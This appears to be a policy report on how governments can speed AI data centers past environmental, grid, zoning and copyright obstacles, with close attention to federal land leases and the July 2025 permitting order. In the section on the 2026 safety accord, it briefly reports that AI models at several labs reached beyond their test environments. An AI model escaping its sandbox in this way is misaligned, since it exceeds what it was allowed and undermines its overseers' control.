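# Can governments override the energy, permitting and copyright obstacles that slow AI?

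## Background: the obstacles and the powers that can remove them

Companies train and run frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, in very large data centers. These need land, electricity and permits, and training also needs huge amounts of text and images. In meeting each need, a developer can run into a law or a shortage that has little to do with AI. The county may have zoned the site for farming, a state agency limits what a gas turbine can emit, the regional grid may have no spare capacity, and most of the books are under copyright. Because data centers are so large, ordinary rules constrain them more than they would a warehouse. The largest may use as much power as a city of a hundred thousand to a million residents, according to law professor James Coleman's *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem* (2026).

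An *indirect brake* is a rule or shortage that slows AI development but exists for another reason, such as protecting clean air, grid reliability or authors' rights. An *override* is a government act that removes or weakens such a brake because officials consider AI a national priority. Many overrides are only *fast-tracking*, in which officials shorten a required procedure but keep the requirement.

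### The law behind the obstacles

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act, or fund or permit a project. Once the study is complete, the agency may still approve a damaging project. A project that involves no federal land, money or permit usually needs no NEPA study. For routine matters, an agency can rely on a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that it has decided need no detailed study. Opponents mostly use NEPA by suing over the quality of the study, which delays the project.

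Pollution permits limit what a plant may emit for as long as it runs. Under the Clean Air Act, state agencies issue many of these permits, following plans that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. Private parties can enforce the act through a citizen suit, a lawsuit against an alleged violator, unless the EPA or the state is already "diligently prosecuting" the violation. A developer with the state's approval may therefore still be sued in federal court, and a faster NEPA study would not prevent that.

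Congress divided authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. States regulate retail sales and local distribution, and they mostly decide where power plants and lines may go. Regional grid operators such as PJM run the transmission system and the wholesale market under FERC's rules. A big data center is hard to place in this division because it buys power as a retail customer but is large enough to affect the interstate system when it connects.

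The arrangement also rests on the long-standing principles that utilities must serve every customer in their territory and that supply should always meet demand. Klass and Owen (2026), in *Allocating Electricity*, point out that there was little reason to doubt either principle while American demand stayed flat. Wiseman and McHale (2026), in *Governing the Energy Bottleneck*, write that the scarcity of grid access that had long frustrated renewable developers now holds up data centers too. Part of that scarcity comes from legal rules on who may connect and in what order. The rest comes from a shortage of power plants, lines and transformers, which officials cannot fix by decree.

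Whether copyright obstructs AI developers depends on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four statutory factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. Because they decide case by case, a developer cannot be sure in advance whether its copying is fair use. An analysis for the California State Assembly counted more than 50 lawsuits over the question. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expects companies to settle or buy licenses rather than risk losing in court, and warns that private licensing deals will entrench the best-funded firms. If that is right, copyright is largely an added expense, and a heavier burden for a small laboratory or a university than for the leading AI companies.

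### Why some people count on them

People who want slower AI progress have noticed that these rules already exist. A new AI statute may take years, and the industry will lobby to weaken it, whereas a copyright or pollution suit can start now. Some campaigners have proposed paying for lawsuits by artists, workers and environmental groups, who have their own grievances but whose suits would also slow the technology. Their model is a climate activist who tries to stop a coal plant by helping villagers who oppose it because it spoils their view, with the villagers doing most of the work.

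The obstacles look formidable enough to give opponents of AI hope. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) defends fair use by arguing that a researcher could never find and negotiate with the millions of people who own the text on the internet. Opponents can hope that the same difficulty will slow AI. According to Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), at least twelve states had seen proposals for data center moratoria by the spring of 2026. Maine's passed both chambers before the governor vetoed it.

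In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centers. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented it as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt new construction until Congress protects the public from AI's dangers, and its findings open with warnings of catastrophe. Strictly speaking, the bill is a direct attempt to slow AI, although it does so by restricting construction.

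Many people who share the worry about AI doubt the method. Commenters on *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, a forum post about using "not in my backyard" politics to slow AI, replied that AI companies would pay more or build elsewhere. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* cites Singapore, which paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022 over energy and land. Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business have since committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. This is good evidence about a single small jurisdiction with willing neighbors, but weaker evidence about a shortage that the neighbors share, such as a lack of turbines.

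The alliance between local opponents of data centers and AI safety advocates is also in doubt. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* observes that residents who defeat a data center in their own neighborhood may then lose interest in AI, and that some of the safety advocates think the complaint about water use is greatly exaggerated. A LessWrong post, *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, adds that the public could come to associate AI safety with weak environmental arguments.

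### The fragility argument

Even if these obstacles slow AI for a while, there is reason to expect them to fail later, because they serve purposes other than reducing AI's dangers. A government keeps a pollution rule as long as the clean air seems worth the rule's drawbacks, including any delay to AI. If officials come to think AI is vital to defense or the economy, the delay will seem worse to them while the value of clean air stays the same. At some point they will prefer to give up the rule, and AI's dangers won't count as a reason to keep it.

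As AI systems become more capable, keeping a restriction based on their dangers means giving up more benefits, but the restriction may also become more necessary. The case for energy, permitting and copyright rules doesn't grow stronger in this way, so governments could override them just when the technology is most powerful. Developers can also comply without any override, by installing cleaner turbines to meet an air standard or buying a license to settle a copyright claim, but neither step makes the resulting model less dangerous.

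The argument assumes that the old rule's value stays the same, which is often false. Wiseman and McHale note that large loads that obtain service are already affecting what other customers pay and may affect reliability. Each new data center then strengthens the case for rules that protect those customers. These customers vote, and their reasons for wanting such rules have nothing to do with AI risk. The argument shows only that a government that values AI more has *no AI-related* reason to keep a rule that slows AI indirectly, so resistance to removing it must come from someone else.

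### AI as a national priority

In the United States, AI infrastructure rose in official standing in 2025. On January 14, in his last week in office, President Biden issued an executive order devoted to it, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. President Trump revoked that order six months later but kept its aim of expanding AI infrastructure. His Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), included AI data centers and their power lines in the industrial plans he tied to national security, prosperity and scientific leadership.

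*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* came out the same month, with sections on building a grid to match the pace of AI and on high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. The policy archive AGORA, which lists it as the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), classifies it as directed mainly at the government itself. The plan set priorities for officials but did not repeal any permit requirements. In June 2026 Trump signed another order, which EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes as an effort to promote innovation, cut burdensome regulation, harden computer systems against attack and protect American inventions from theft by adversaries.

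On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains. In an order issued the same day and announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.

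The accord is a safety document. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

- controls inside the company on what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company repairs what they find

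The companies also pledged to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. None of these commitments is legally binding, though Trump called the accord morally binding and its text leaves open the possibility of a later law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

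The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that at the same event Trump repeated his support for building data centers fast and promised that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities" that host them. A government that makes a technology a priority may do more than speed it up. It also has reason to worry when the technology goes wrong, and may replace accidental controls with deliberate ones. In September 2026 the deliberate controls were voluntary, covered only the conduct of models, and did nothing to slow construction.

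### One refusal, many approvals

People who want a project built may still be unable to build it, a difficulty Coleman calls the *jurisdictional anticommons*. An anticommons is a resource that lies idle because too many people can forbid its use, unlike a commons, which is exhausted because too many people can use it. In *The Jurisdictional Anticommons*, Coleman first applied the idea to pipelines and power lines, which every jurisdiction along the route may be able to veto.

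In his 2026 essay, Coleman extends this argument to the infrastructure behind data centers. A major project may need dozens of approvals under federal, state and local law, and the developer has to keep every one valid until the work is finished. Any single court or official can stop the project. Coleman concludes that a president can kill a project far more easily than complete one, and his examples come from both parties. Barack Obama blocked the Keystone XL oil pipeline but could not get high-speed rail built. His administration approved the Dakota Access Pipeline, then withheld an easement the pipeline needed after protests grew. The Trump administration cited national security to halt offshore wind farms that already had their permits, and it gives the same reason for speeding up data centers.

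When a project needs many approvals, overriding one of them helps a lot only if that approval was unlikely compared with the rest. Suppose a project needs 20 independent approvals, each with a 97 percent chance of being granted. Its chance of getting all 20 is about 54 percent (0.97 to the 20th power), and a president who guarantees one of them raises that only to 56 percent. If one approval instead has a 50 percent chance and the other 19 stay at 97 percent, the project has a 28 percent chance, and guaranteeing that one approval doubles it to 56 percent.

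The idea fits some parts of the AI build-out better than others. If one county refuses a data center, the developer can often build it in another, which was the commenters' objection to using zoning to slow AI. The power and gas lines that supply a data center are harder to relocate because they have to cross the land between their two ends. Coleman reports that more than 80 percent of renewable projects that seek a grid connection drop out before they get permission. Some of those applications were no doubt speculative, so the figure overstates how many projects the process itself stops.

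### Six means of override

A government that wants to remove an indirect brake has roughly six ways to go about it.

| Means | Who must consent | How it can come undone |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the project to federal land | The agency that holds the land, a developer willing to lease it, and a utility or grid operator if the site needs outside power | A later administration stops offering sites; a court voids the approval |
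| Shortening federal procedure | The agencies that run the procedure, within limits that Congress set | A new president revokes the order; a court finds the shortened study inadequate |
| Directing a regulator | A majority of the members, where the regulator is an independent commission like FERC | A later majority rewrites the rule; a court strikes it down |
| Taking a side in court | The judge | An appeals court reverses; a new administration withdraws the government's support |
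| Emergency power | At first, only the official who holds the power | The order expires; a court finds that the facts do not justify it |
| A new statute | The House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto | Congress repeals it; a court holds it unconstitutional |

The president or his officials can set the first five in motion without Congress, which makes them appealing but also weak. An executive order cannot change a statute, and Trump told agencies to carry out Order 14318 "consistent with applicable law". A new president can also cancel a predecessor's orders. Biden's infrastructure order lasted a little over six months, and lenders know that this is short compared with the life of a power plant.

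Each of the five powers also addresses only part of the problem. Building on federal land may free a developer from much local zoning, but turbines there still need air permits. The energy secretary can propose a rule to FERC, but the commissioners decide whether to adopt it. Mondaq's *The New Political Economy of Data Center Power* describes one such proposal from the Energy Department, on large electricity customers. In court, the Justice Department can file a statement of interest, which gives a judge the government's view of someone else's case but does not bind the judge. It can also try to join a case and end it, as it did in the pollution suit over xAI's gas turbines. Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order a power plant to run in an emergency, which may keep an old plant open but does not add a new one.

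A statute could do nearly all of this at once and would outlast the president who signed it. In December 2025 Trump asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would displace conflicting state laws on AI. But according to Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth*, his order also specified that the draft should leave alone "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on data center infrastructure. The administration had declared AI essential to national security, yet it chose to spare the states' data center rules while considering the one instrument strong enough to override them. That counts against any simple version of the fragility argument, although the instruction covered only a recommendation to Congress and Trump could quickly withdraw it.

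### The constraint that sets the date

Even an override that survives in court may save no time. Take a hypothetical campus that will draw 300 megawatts. Before it can open, it needs an environmental review that lasts 12 months, gas turbines that the manufacturer will deliver in 36, and a grid connection that will take 48. The developer starts all three on the same day. The campus opens when the slowest is ready:

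finishing date = max(12, 36, 48) = 48 months

If the government cuts the review to one month, the finishing date is max(1, 36, 48), which is still 48 months. The review is more than 90 percent shorter, but the campus opens on the same day as before. The grid connection is the *binding constraint*, the obstacle that sets the finishing date, so removing any other obstacle saves no time.

Faster grid work would help, but the campus would still have to wait for its turbines. If the connection took 24 months instead of 48, the campus would open at month 36, only 12 months sooner.

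The result depends on the three tracks running side by side. If the lender instead refuses to pay for turbines or grid work until the review is over, the project takes 12 plus 48 months, or 60. Cutting the review to one month then reduces the total to 49, so the project finishes the full 11 months sooner. To judge a claim about faster permitting, one therefore has to know what else was waiting for the permit, not just how long the old review took.

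A developer may also change the list. If the campus can run on its own turbines, it opens at month 36 and connects to the grid later. xAI made this kind of choice when it brought in its own generators. The campus can then open without waiting in the grid operator's queue, but the developer must run a power plant under the Clean Air Act.

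## Data centers on federal land

A developer that leases its site from a federal agency deals with a single landlord and may not be subject to county zoning. President Biden tried to use that advantage for AI in Executive Order 14141, issued in January 2025. He told the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each by the end of February and to choose developers by June 30. Construction was due to start by January 1, 2026, and the data centers were due to reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

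Biden attached conditions that a private landowner would be unlikely to impose. A developer had to pay the full cost, follow labor standards and bring in enough new clean power to cover the data center's demand. It also had to meet security standards and evaluate how AI models developed on the site could affect national security. The security and evaluation requirements were deliberate controls on AI, and the government could demand them because it owned the land.

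### From sixteen sites to four

The Energy Department kept looking for land after Trump took office. In April 2025 it named 16 candidate sites, including national laboratories and old nuclear weapons plants. In July Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instructions on clean power and model evaluations. The same month the department picked four of the 16 sites: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which once made plutonium for warheads. Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared the effort to a new Manhattan Project.

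In September the department asked companies to propose projects at its Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River sites, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). The winners would build, run and eventually dismantle the projects, and would have to arrange their own connection agreements with a utility. The request for Paducah followed in November, more than four months after Biden's deadline for choosing developers.

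### The Energy Department's sites in 2026

The table gives the most advanced step reported at each site. Portsmouth, a former enrichment plant in Ohio, was on the list of 16 but not among the four. The table includes it because the department later took it up and it has become the largest project.

| Site | Developer | Planned data center capacity | Furthest step reported | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
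| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra building the power supply | 1.8 GW | Partners announced July 2026; department still working on the lease in August | 2 GW of new gas and up to 2.6 GW of batteries planned; supply agreement needs state approval |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | Lease negotiations from July 2026 | 2 GW on site, gas first and nuclear later |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | Department turned proposals down for now, August 2026 | None |
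| Idaho National Laboratory | No choice reported | No figure reported | First proposals due November 2025 | Left to the bidders |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, with OpenAI renting about 8 GW | 10 GW | Groundbreaking ceremony March 2026; department still working on the lease in August | Existing grid for the first 0.8 GW, then more than 9 GW of new gas |

Paducah is the furthest along of the original four sites. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and gives 2031 as the expected end of construction, four years after the date Biden had set for full operation. At Savannah River, the government has only selected a company to negotiate with, the engineering contractor Amentum, which would take the land in phases, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected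 for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

The department offered two parcels at Oak Ridge, of 95 and 150 acres, and companies submitted proposals before the December 2025 deadline. According to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, a department spokesman said in August 2026 that it was declining the proposals for now to concentrate on completing and signing the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. He gave no other reason. The two counties around Oak Ridge were adopting two-year moratoria on data centers at the time, but neither applies in the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own zoning, so there is little reason to attribute the decision to the counties.

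The department had about 44,000 acres to offer in Idaho, about 14 times what it offered at Savannah River. Yet Idaho was not one of the two sites whose leases the department was trying to finish in August, which suggests that developers' main obstacle was not a shortage of land.

Much of the Portsmouth project may not be on federal land. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, announced its 10-gigawatt campus in March 2026 for the site of the old enrichment plant, but its permit applications cover a little over 1,000 acres of nearby private land that the company has options to buy. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, writes that it is unclear whether the buildings OpenAI will rent, or at least the first of them, will be on government land. SB Energy hoped to start construction on the private parcels in October.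 The company may be looking at private land because the old plant is still undergoing a long radioactive cleanup.

### Military bases

The Army has its own leasing law, Title 10, Section 2667 of the US Code, which lets it rent out land it wants to keep but isn't using. The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. In March 2026 the Army conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle to develop about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne to develop about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) describes the deal as "not yet final" and the choice as the start of a period of exclusive negotiation. The Army hoped for initial operation at Fort Bliss in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, and at Dugway in fiscal 2029.

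Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that both leases last 50 years. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in exchange, the Army will get a dedicated share of each data center's computing power for weapons systems and military planning.

On November 19 the Army invited proposals for nine more bases, each in a different state, with bids due on January 18, 2027. They include Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Hood in Texas and Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington. Cook (2026) reports in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* that the leases would run for 25 years, with a possible extension. The Army mainly wants electricity from these projects. Companies may propose a power plant alone, but any data center must come with one. If the grid fails, the plant must restore power to the base within an hour and maintain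 it for at least 14 days. The Pentagon now wants most bases to be able to run for three months without outside supplies, and a private tenant's power plant would help meet that target.

The Army most wants hardened, isolated data center campuses fit for top secret work, and large commercial AI facilities are its second choice, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). Tenants must keep water use net-neutral or better, obtain their own permits and restore the land to its earlier condition before the lease ends, terms that a developer who buys farmland does not face.

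The Air Force has been slower. In 2025 it sought developers for five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia, and it later added three in Alaska, according to 李's *以土地换算力*, a Chinese report on the Pentagon's exchange of land for computing power. In August 2026 most of the projects after the Army's first two were still out to bid and had no formal contract. The Army was then considering Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, among other bases, and both appeared on its November list.

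### How far the government's immunity covers a tenant

*Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, gives two reasons officials are using federal land: to speed up AI and to get past growing local opposition. Whether they can achieve the second depends on constitutional law, which bars states and counties from regulating the federal government unless Congress consents. A county therefore cannot apply its zoning code to an office the Army builds on its own base, but it is less clear whether it could apply the code to a building on federal land that Brookfield owns and runs for paying customers.

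In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), a worker injured at the Portsmouth plant sought extra compensation because the contractor that ran the plant had broken an Ohio safety rule. The Supreme Court said that a federally owned facility performing a federal function is shielded from direct state regulation even if a private contractor does the work, and it allowed Ohio's rule only because Congress had authorized it. Renting servers to OpenAI is much less clearly a federal function than enriching uranium for the government, and a judge could well treat the tenant as an ordinary business that leases federal land. The top secret campuses that the Army prefers would have a far better claim to that protection.

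A commercial tenant can instead argue that federal law governing the land displaces the local rule. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock Co.* (1987), a company wanted to mine limestone in a national forest without a state permit. The justices assumed that California could not dictate how the land was used, but they held that the state could still require a permit that limited environmental damage. They were interpreting the laws on mining and national forests, so the result may not fully apply to an Army or Energy Department lease. If it does, a tenant could probably ignore a county ban on data centers, because the ban regulates land use. A limit on generator noise would be closer to environmental regulation, so the tenant might have to obey it.

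Tenants on some bases have stronger protection from state law. Where a state long ago ceded its lawmaking power over the land to Congress, most laws the state passed afterward do not apply there, even to private businesses, unless Congress allows it. The state laws that apply can therefore differ between two parcels of the same base.

State and local governments can also tax the tenant's interest in land leased under Section 2667, but they can't impose a special tax on federal tenants, such as a data center company on a military base. In *Phillips Chemical Co. v. Dumas Independent School District* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a Texas tax on a company that leased an industrial plant from the federal government because Texas taxed tenants of its own property more lightly.

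The federal government may not need to override local authorities at Paducah. Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman who lobbied Wright for the project, said that state and local officials strongly supported it.

The more certain benefit is that the government already owns the land. At Savannah River it could offer 3,103 acres in ten tracts without asking neighbors to sell, while SB Energy had to negotiate options with several landowners for a third as much land.

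### The lease brings in NEPA

Signing a lease is a federal decision, so NEPA can apply to a data center on an Army base even if it wouldn't apply to the same project on private land. The Army has to consider the environmental effects before it signs. The Army Corps of Engineers is negotiating the leases for Fort Bliss and Dugway and doing the environmental review. An agency may be able to use a categorical exclusion or the faster procedures that Trump ordered in July 2025, but it needs a lawful basis, which opponents can challenge in federal court.

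Building on federal land can therefore replace a county zoning hearing with a federal study. This often helps a developer whose county is hostile to the project, but it hurts one whose county would have approved it in two months.

Local officials who lose their zoning power over a project can still oppose it. South of Boise, a company has proposed a data center of four million square feet on federal Bureau of Land Management land, separate from the Idaho National Laboratory site. McCandless reports in *Data center project highlights concerns on public land use* that city officials and environmental groups oppose the project, although the bureau is still at an early stage of planning. If the bureau prepares a NEPA study, these opponents can use their comments on it to build a later lawsuit.

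Other federal laws also apply because the government owns the land. One of the Oak Ridge parcels included 83 acres of the Manhattan Project National Historical Park, where a plant called K-25 enriched uranium for atomic bombs. The National Historic Preservation Act would have required the department to consider the effect on the historic site before leasing the parcel.

Projects on private land can also be subject to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). SB Energy has asked Ohio's environmental agency for permission to fill streams and wetlands on its private parcels near Portsmouth. If those waters fall under the federal Clean Water Act, the company also needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which must comply with NEPA before granting one.

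### Power, permits and contamination

Leasing federal land to a data center does not provide electricity that the region lacks. But the former enrichment plants have an advantage because utilities built heavy transmission lines to supply gaseous diffusion, which used enormous amounts of power. The Department of Energy lists existing transmission capacity among Paducah's attractions. At Portsmouth, the existing grid will mainly supply the first 800 megawatts in 2028, which is only 8 percent of the plan. For the rest, SB Energy intends to spend $33 billion on gas plants and more than $4 billion on transmission lines.

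State regulators keep their authority over much of the process of powering data centers on federal land. A local cooperative will supply Brookfield's retail power at Paducah, and the Department of Energy acknowledges that the Kentucky Public Service Commission still has to approve the supply agreement. The commission could refuse, even though the energy secretary has tied the project to winning the AI race. Refusal seems unlikely given the support that Barr describes, but the commission could attach conditions to protect other customers.

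Gas turbines on federal land need air permits, usually from the state. The Supreme Court held in *Hancock v. Train* (1976) that federal installations in Kentucky did not need state permits, but Congress changed the law the following year. The government must now get state permits for its own sources of pollution, so a private tenant is unlikely to be exempt. The two gigawatts of gas turbines planned for Paducah and the larger fleet planned for Portsmouth both need air permits from state agencies. Discharges into rivers generally need permits too, most of which the states issue.

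Unlike ordinary industrial parks, the nuclear sites need long cleanups. The department expects to finish the one at Paducah in 2065, at a cost of about $17 billion, according to the Associated Press report *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (ABC News, 2026). Contractors still have to demolish buildings, dismantle the uranium-processing equipment and treat a large plume of polluted groundwater. Brookfield will build during this work, which is expected to continue for more than thirty years after the company's project is due to be completed.

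Contamination can also give another agency a say over the lease. One statute that the Energy Department uses to lease land at old weapons sites requires it to seek the EPA's agreement if the site is on the national list of the most polluted places, as Paducah is. Otherwise, the department must seek the state's agreement. Regulators consider whether the lease is consistent with public health and safety, a review that a clean private site would not need.

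### How much capacity is at stake

The data centers planned at Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River total 12.8 gigawatts. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in December 2024 that American data centers would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028, up from 176 in 2023. If data centers draw half their capacity on average, as the researchers assumed, capacity would grow from about 40 gigawatts to between 74 and 132, an increase of 34 to 92 gigawatts in five years. The projection came before companies announced their largest campuses, so it may be too low.

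The three federal projects would total 12.8 gigawatts, or between 14 and 38 percent of that growth, but almost none of this will be ready by 2028. The only part scheduled by then is the first 0.8 gigawatts at Portsmouth, about 1 to 2 percent of the growth, and SB Energy may well build it on private land. Without Portsmouth, the total falls to 2.8 gigawatts, most of it due in 2031.

The Army's first two projects are probably much smaller. 李 puts each at around $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for Paducah. The figures may cover different things, since the Paducah total may include the chips, but differences in accounting alone can't explain a fiftyfold gap.

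Some of this capacity would still be built if the government withdrew its land. Brookfield could look for another site with good transmission, and SB Energy has already found one across the road. Using federal land adds to national capacity only when a developer could not have found a comparable site elsewhere, or would have found one later. That sometimes happens, because sites with spare transmission, few neighbors and several thousand acres under a single owner are rare. But most of the electricity for these campuses must come from plants that nobody has built yet, and a developer on private land would be waiting for the same turbines.

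## Faster environmental review under the July 2025 executive order

Executive Order 14318, which Trump signed on July 23, 2025, was meant to shorten federal review of large AI projects on private as well as federal land. He could only speed up reviews within existing statutes. In December 2026 Congress changed the most important of these, NEPA, and went much further than the order.

### Which projects qualify

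The order, as printed in the Federal Register, defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. That includes training models, running them, simulation and generating synthetic data. Its benefits go to "qualifying projects", which must meet any one of four tests:

- the sponsor has committed at least $500 million
- the project adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load
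- the project protects national security
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy has designated it

Every data center project passes the 100-megawatt test, because the order defines such a project as one that exceeds 100 megawatts. A 60-megawatt AI data center falls outside that definition, so it could not qualify even by designation. The other tests matter mainly for suppliers. The order also covers chip factories, transmission lines, gas pipelines and equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, so a $600 million turbine factory qualifies however little electricity it uses. The order does not list wind or solar equipment.

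### What a president can order alone

A president can set deadlines for agencies and tell them which projects to handle first. To change a regulation, an agency must usually propose the new text, take public comments and be ready to defend the result in court.

| Instruction | What it takes to carry it out |
|---|---|
| List existing categorical exclusions within 10 days | An internal search by each agency |
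| Create new exclusions for qualifying projects | A documented finding that such actions normally have no significant effect |
| Presume that federal funding below half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA | Agencies can apply the presumption, but a judge may find that it conflicts with the statute |
| Put projects on the federal permitting dashboard | The permitting council can post them; fuller treatment depends on criteria in a 2015 law |
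| Review the nationwide wetland permits within 180 days | The Army can do the review alone, but a new permit needs public notice and comment |
| Consult once on wildlife for ten years of construction | The agencies can do this under existing law, with the same standard of protection |
| Ease air, water and waste rules | Rulemaking by the EPA, or Congress where the statute itself is the obstacle |
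| Find polluted sites for reuse and write guidance | The EPA can do both alone, but cleanup duties remain |

Opponents would gain little by suing over the order itself, because it creates no enforceable rights and injures nobody until an agency acts on it. They have to wait for a particular rule, exclusion or permit and challenge that.

### Exclusions and partial funding

Before relying on a categorical exclusion, an agency has to check that nothing unusual about the site calls for a detailed study. Since 2023, agencies have been able to adopt each other's exclusions, which is why Trump wanted the lists within ten days. If the Energy Department has an exclusion for short power lines, for example, the Army could adopt it for a line to a data center on one of its bases.

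New exclusions are harder to justify. The AI Action Plan, released the same day as the order, recommended one for data center actions "that do not normally have a significant effect on the environment", according to Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025). A fiber-optic cable or a soil survey could meet that condition, but an agency would struggle to show that a gigawatt campus with its own gas plant meets it.

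Trump told the commerce secretary to offer qualifying projects loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements, but federal money can bring a private project under NEPA. Congress had narrowed the law in 2023 as part of a deal to raise the debt ceiling. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *How Does the Fiscal Responsibility Act Reform Permitting and Environmental Review?* (2023) summarizes the changes, one of which exempted financial aid when the agency has too little control over how the recipient uses it. Under the order's funding rule, agencies should presume that they lack such control if they pay less than half the cost.

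The order presumes that federal funding below 50 percent of a project's cost does not trigger a NEPA study. A $4 billion federal loan toward a $10 billion campus would fall under that presumption, but a $5 billion loan would not. However, the statute's test is the agency's control over the project, and a lender with a 20 percent share can dictate much of the design. A judge could therefore reject the presumption if the agency had imposed detailed conditions.

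### The dashboard, wetlands and wildlife

The permitting dashboard is a public website where agencies post the schedule for each federal approval a project needs. It is part of FAST-41, a program named after Title 41 of the 2015 highway law that created it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress*, the program covers infrastructure projects that cost more than $200 million and need several federal permits or a full environmental study, and it aims to finish their reviews in two years. Under the order, officials can first list a data center just to make its schedule public, then move it into full coverage if it is eligible.

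The Compute Law Blog reports a dedicated FAST-41 program for data centers. The program saves time by making agencies work in parallel and explain missed deadlines, but they still have to do every study. The blog says it could save roughly 18 months, a figure apparently taken from the permitting council's own list of accomplishments. That figure probably overstates the program's effect, because sponsors with well-prepared applications are the most likely to join.

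The clearest result of the order's permitting agenda is a change to wetlands permits. The Army Corps of Engineers issues nationwide permits for small fills of protected wetlands and streams, which approve a class of work in advance. According to the same blog, the Corps explicitly included AI data centers when it reissued these permits in 2026. The permit for commercial buildings allows a developer to destroy up to half an acre of protected water. That is a tight limit for a site like Project Bolt, a proposed Pennsylvania campus that could occupy 700 acres. But the limit applies only to the water the developer fills, so a careful layout can often stay within it.

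The order's change to wildlife consultation is narrower. Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must consult wildlife officials before it approves anything that may harm a protected species. Trump ordered a single consultation to cover common construction work over ten years, so that officials don't have to start again for each building. But it covers only federal sites that the interior and energy secretaries choose, so a developer with a private site gets no direct benefit.

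### Air rules and polluted sites

Trump asked the EPA to develop or modify regulations under the Clean Air Act and several other laws. In September 2025 the agency announced that it would let companies start building before they have an air permit, as long as they build only the parts of a plant that emit nothing. That could save months, because companies could lay foundations while they wait for the permit, but the EPA has to change its rules first, and many states would have to change theirs. On December 11 the EPA opened a web page for data centers that collects existing guidance, modeling tools and past letters on air permits, as TechInformed reports. The page may save developers some searching, but it does not change any emission limit.

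The EPA also had until January 19, 2026 to write guidance on reusing polluted sites. That instruction had little to do with the leading examples of such reuse, the old nuclear sites at Paducah and Savannah River, because the Energy Department had already listed both as candidates.

### The Supreme Court narrows the study

Two months before the order, the Supreme Court had made NEPA studies easier to defend in court. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board approved the railway after a study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval, partly because the board had not fully examined the extra drilling in the basin or the refining on the Gulf Coast. On May 29, 2025, the justices reversed the appeals court without dissent.

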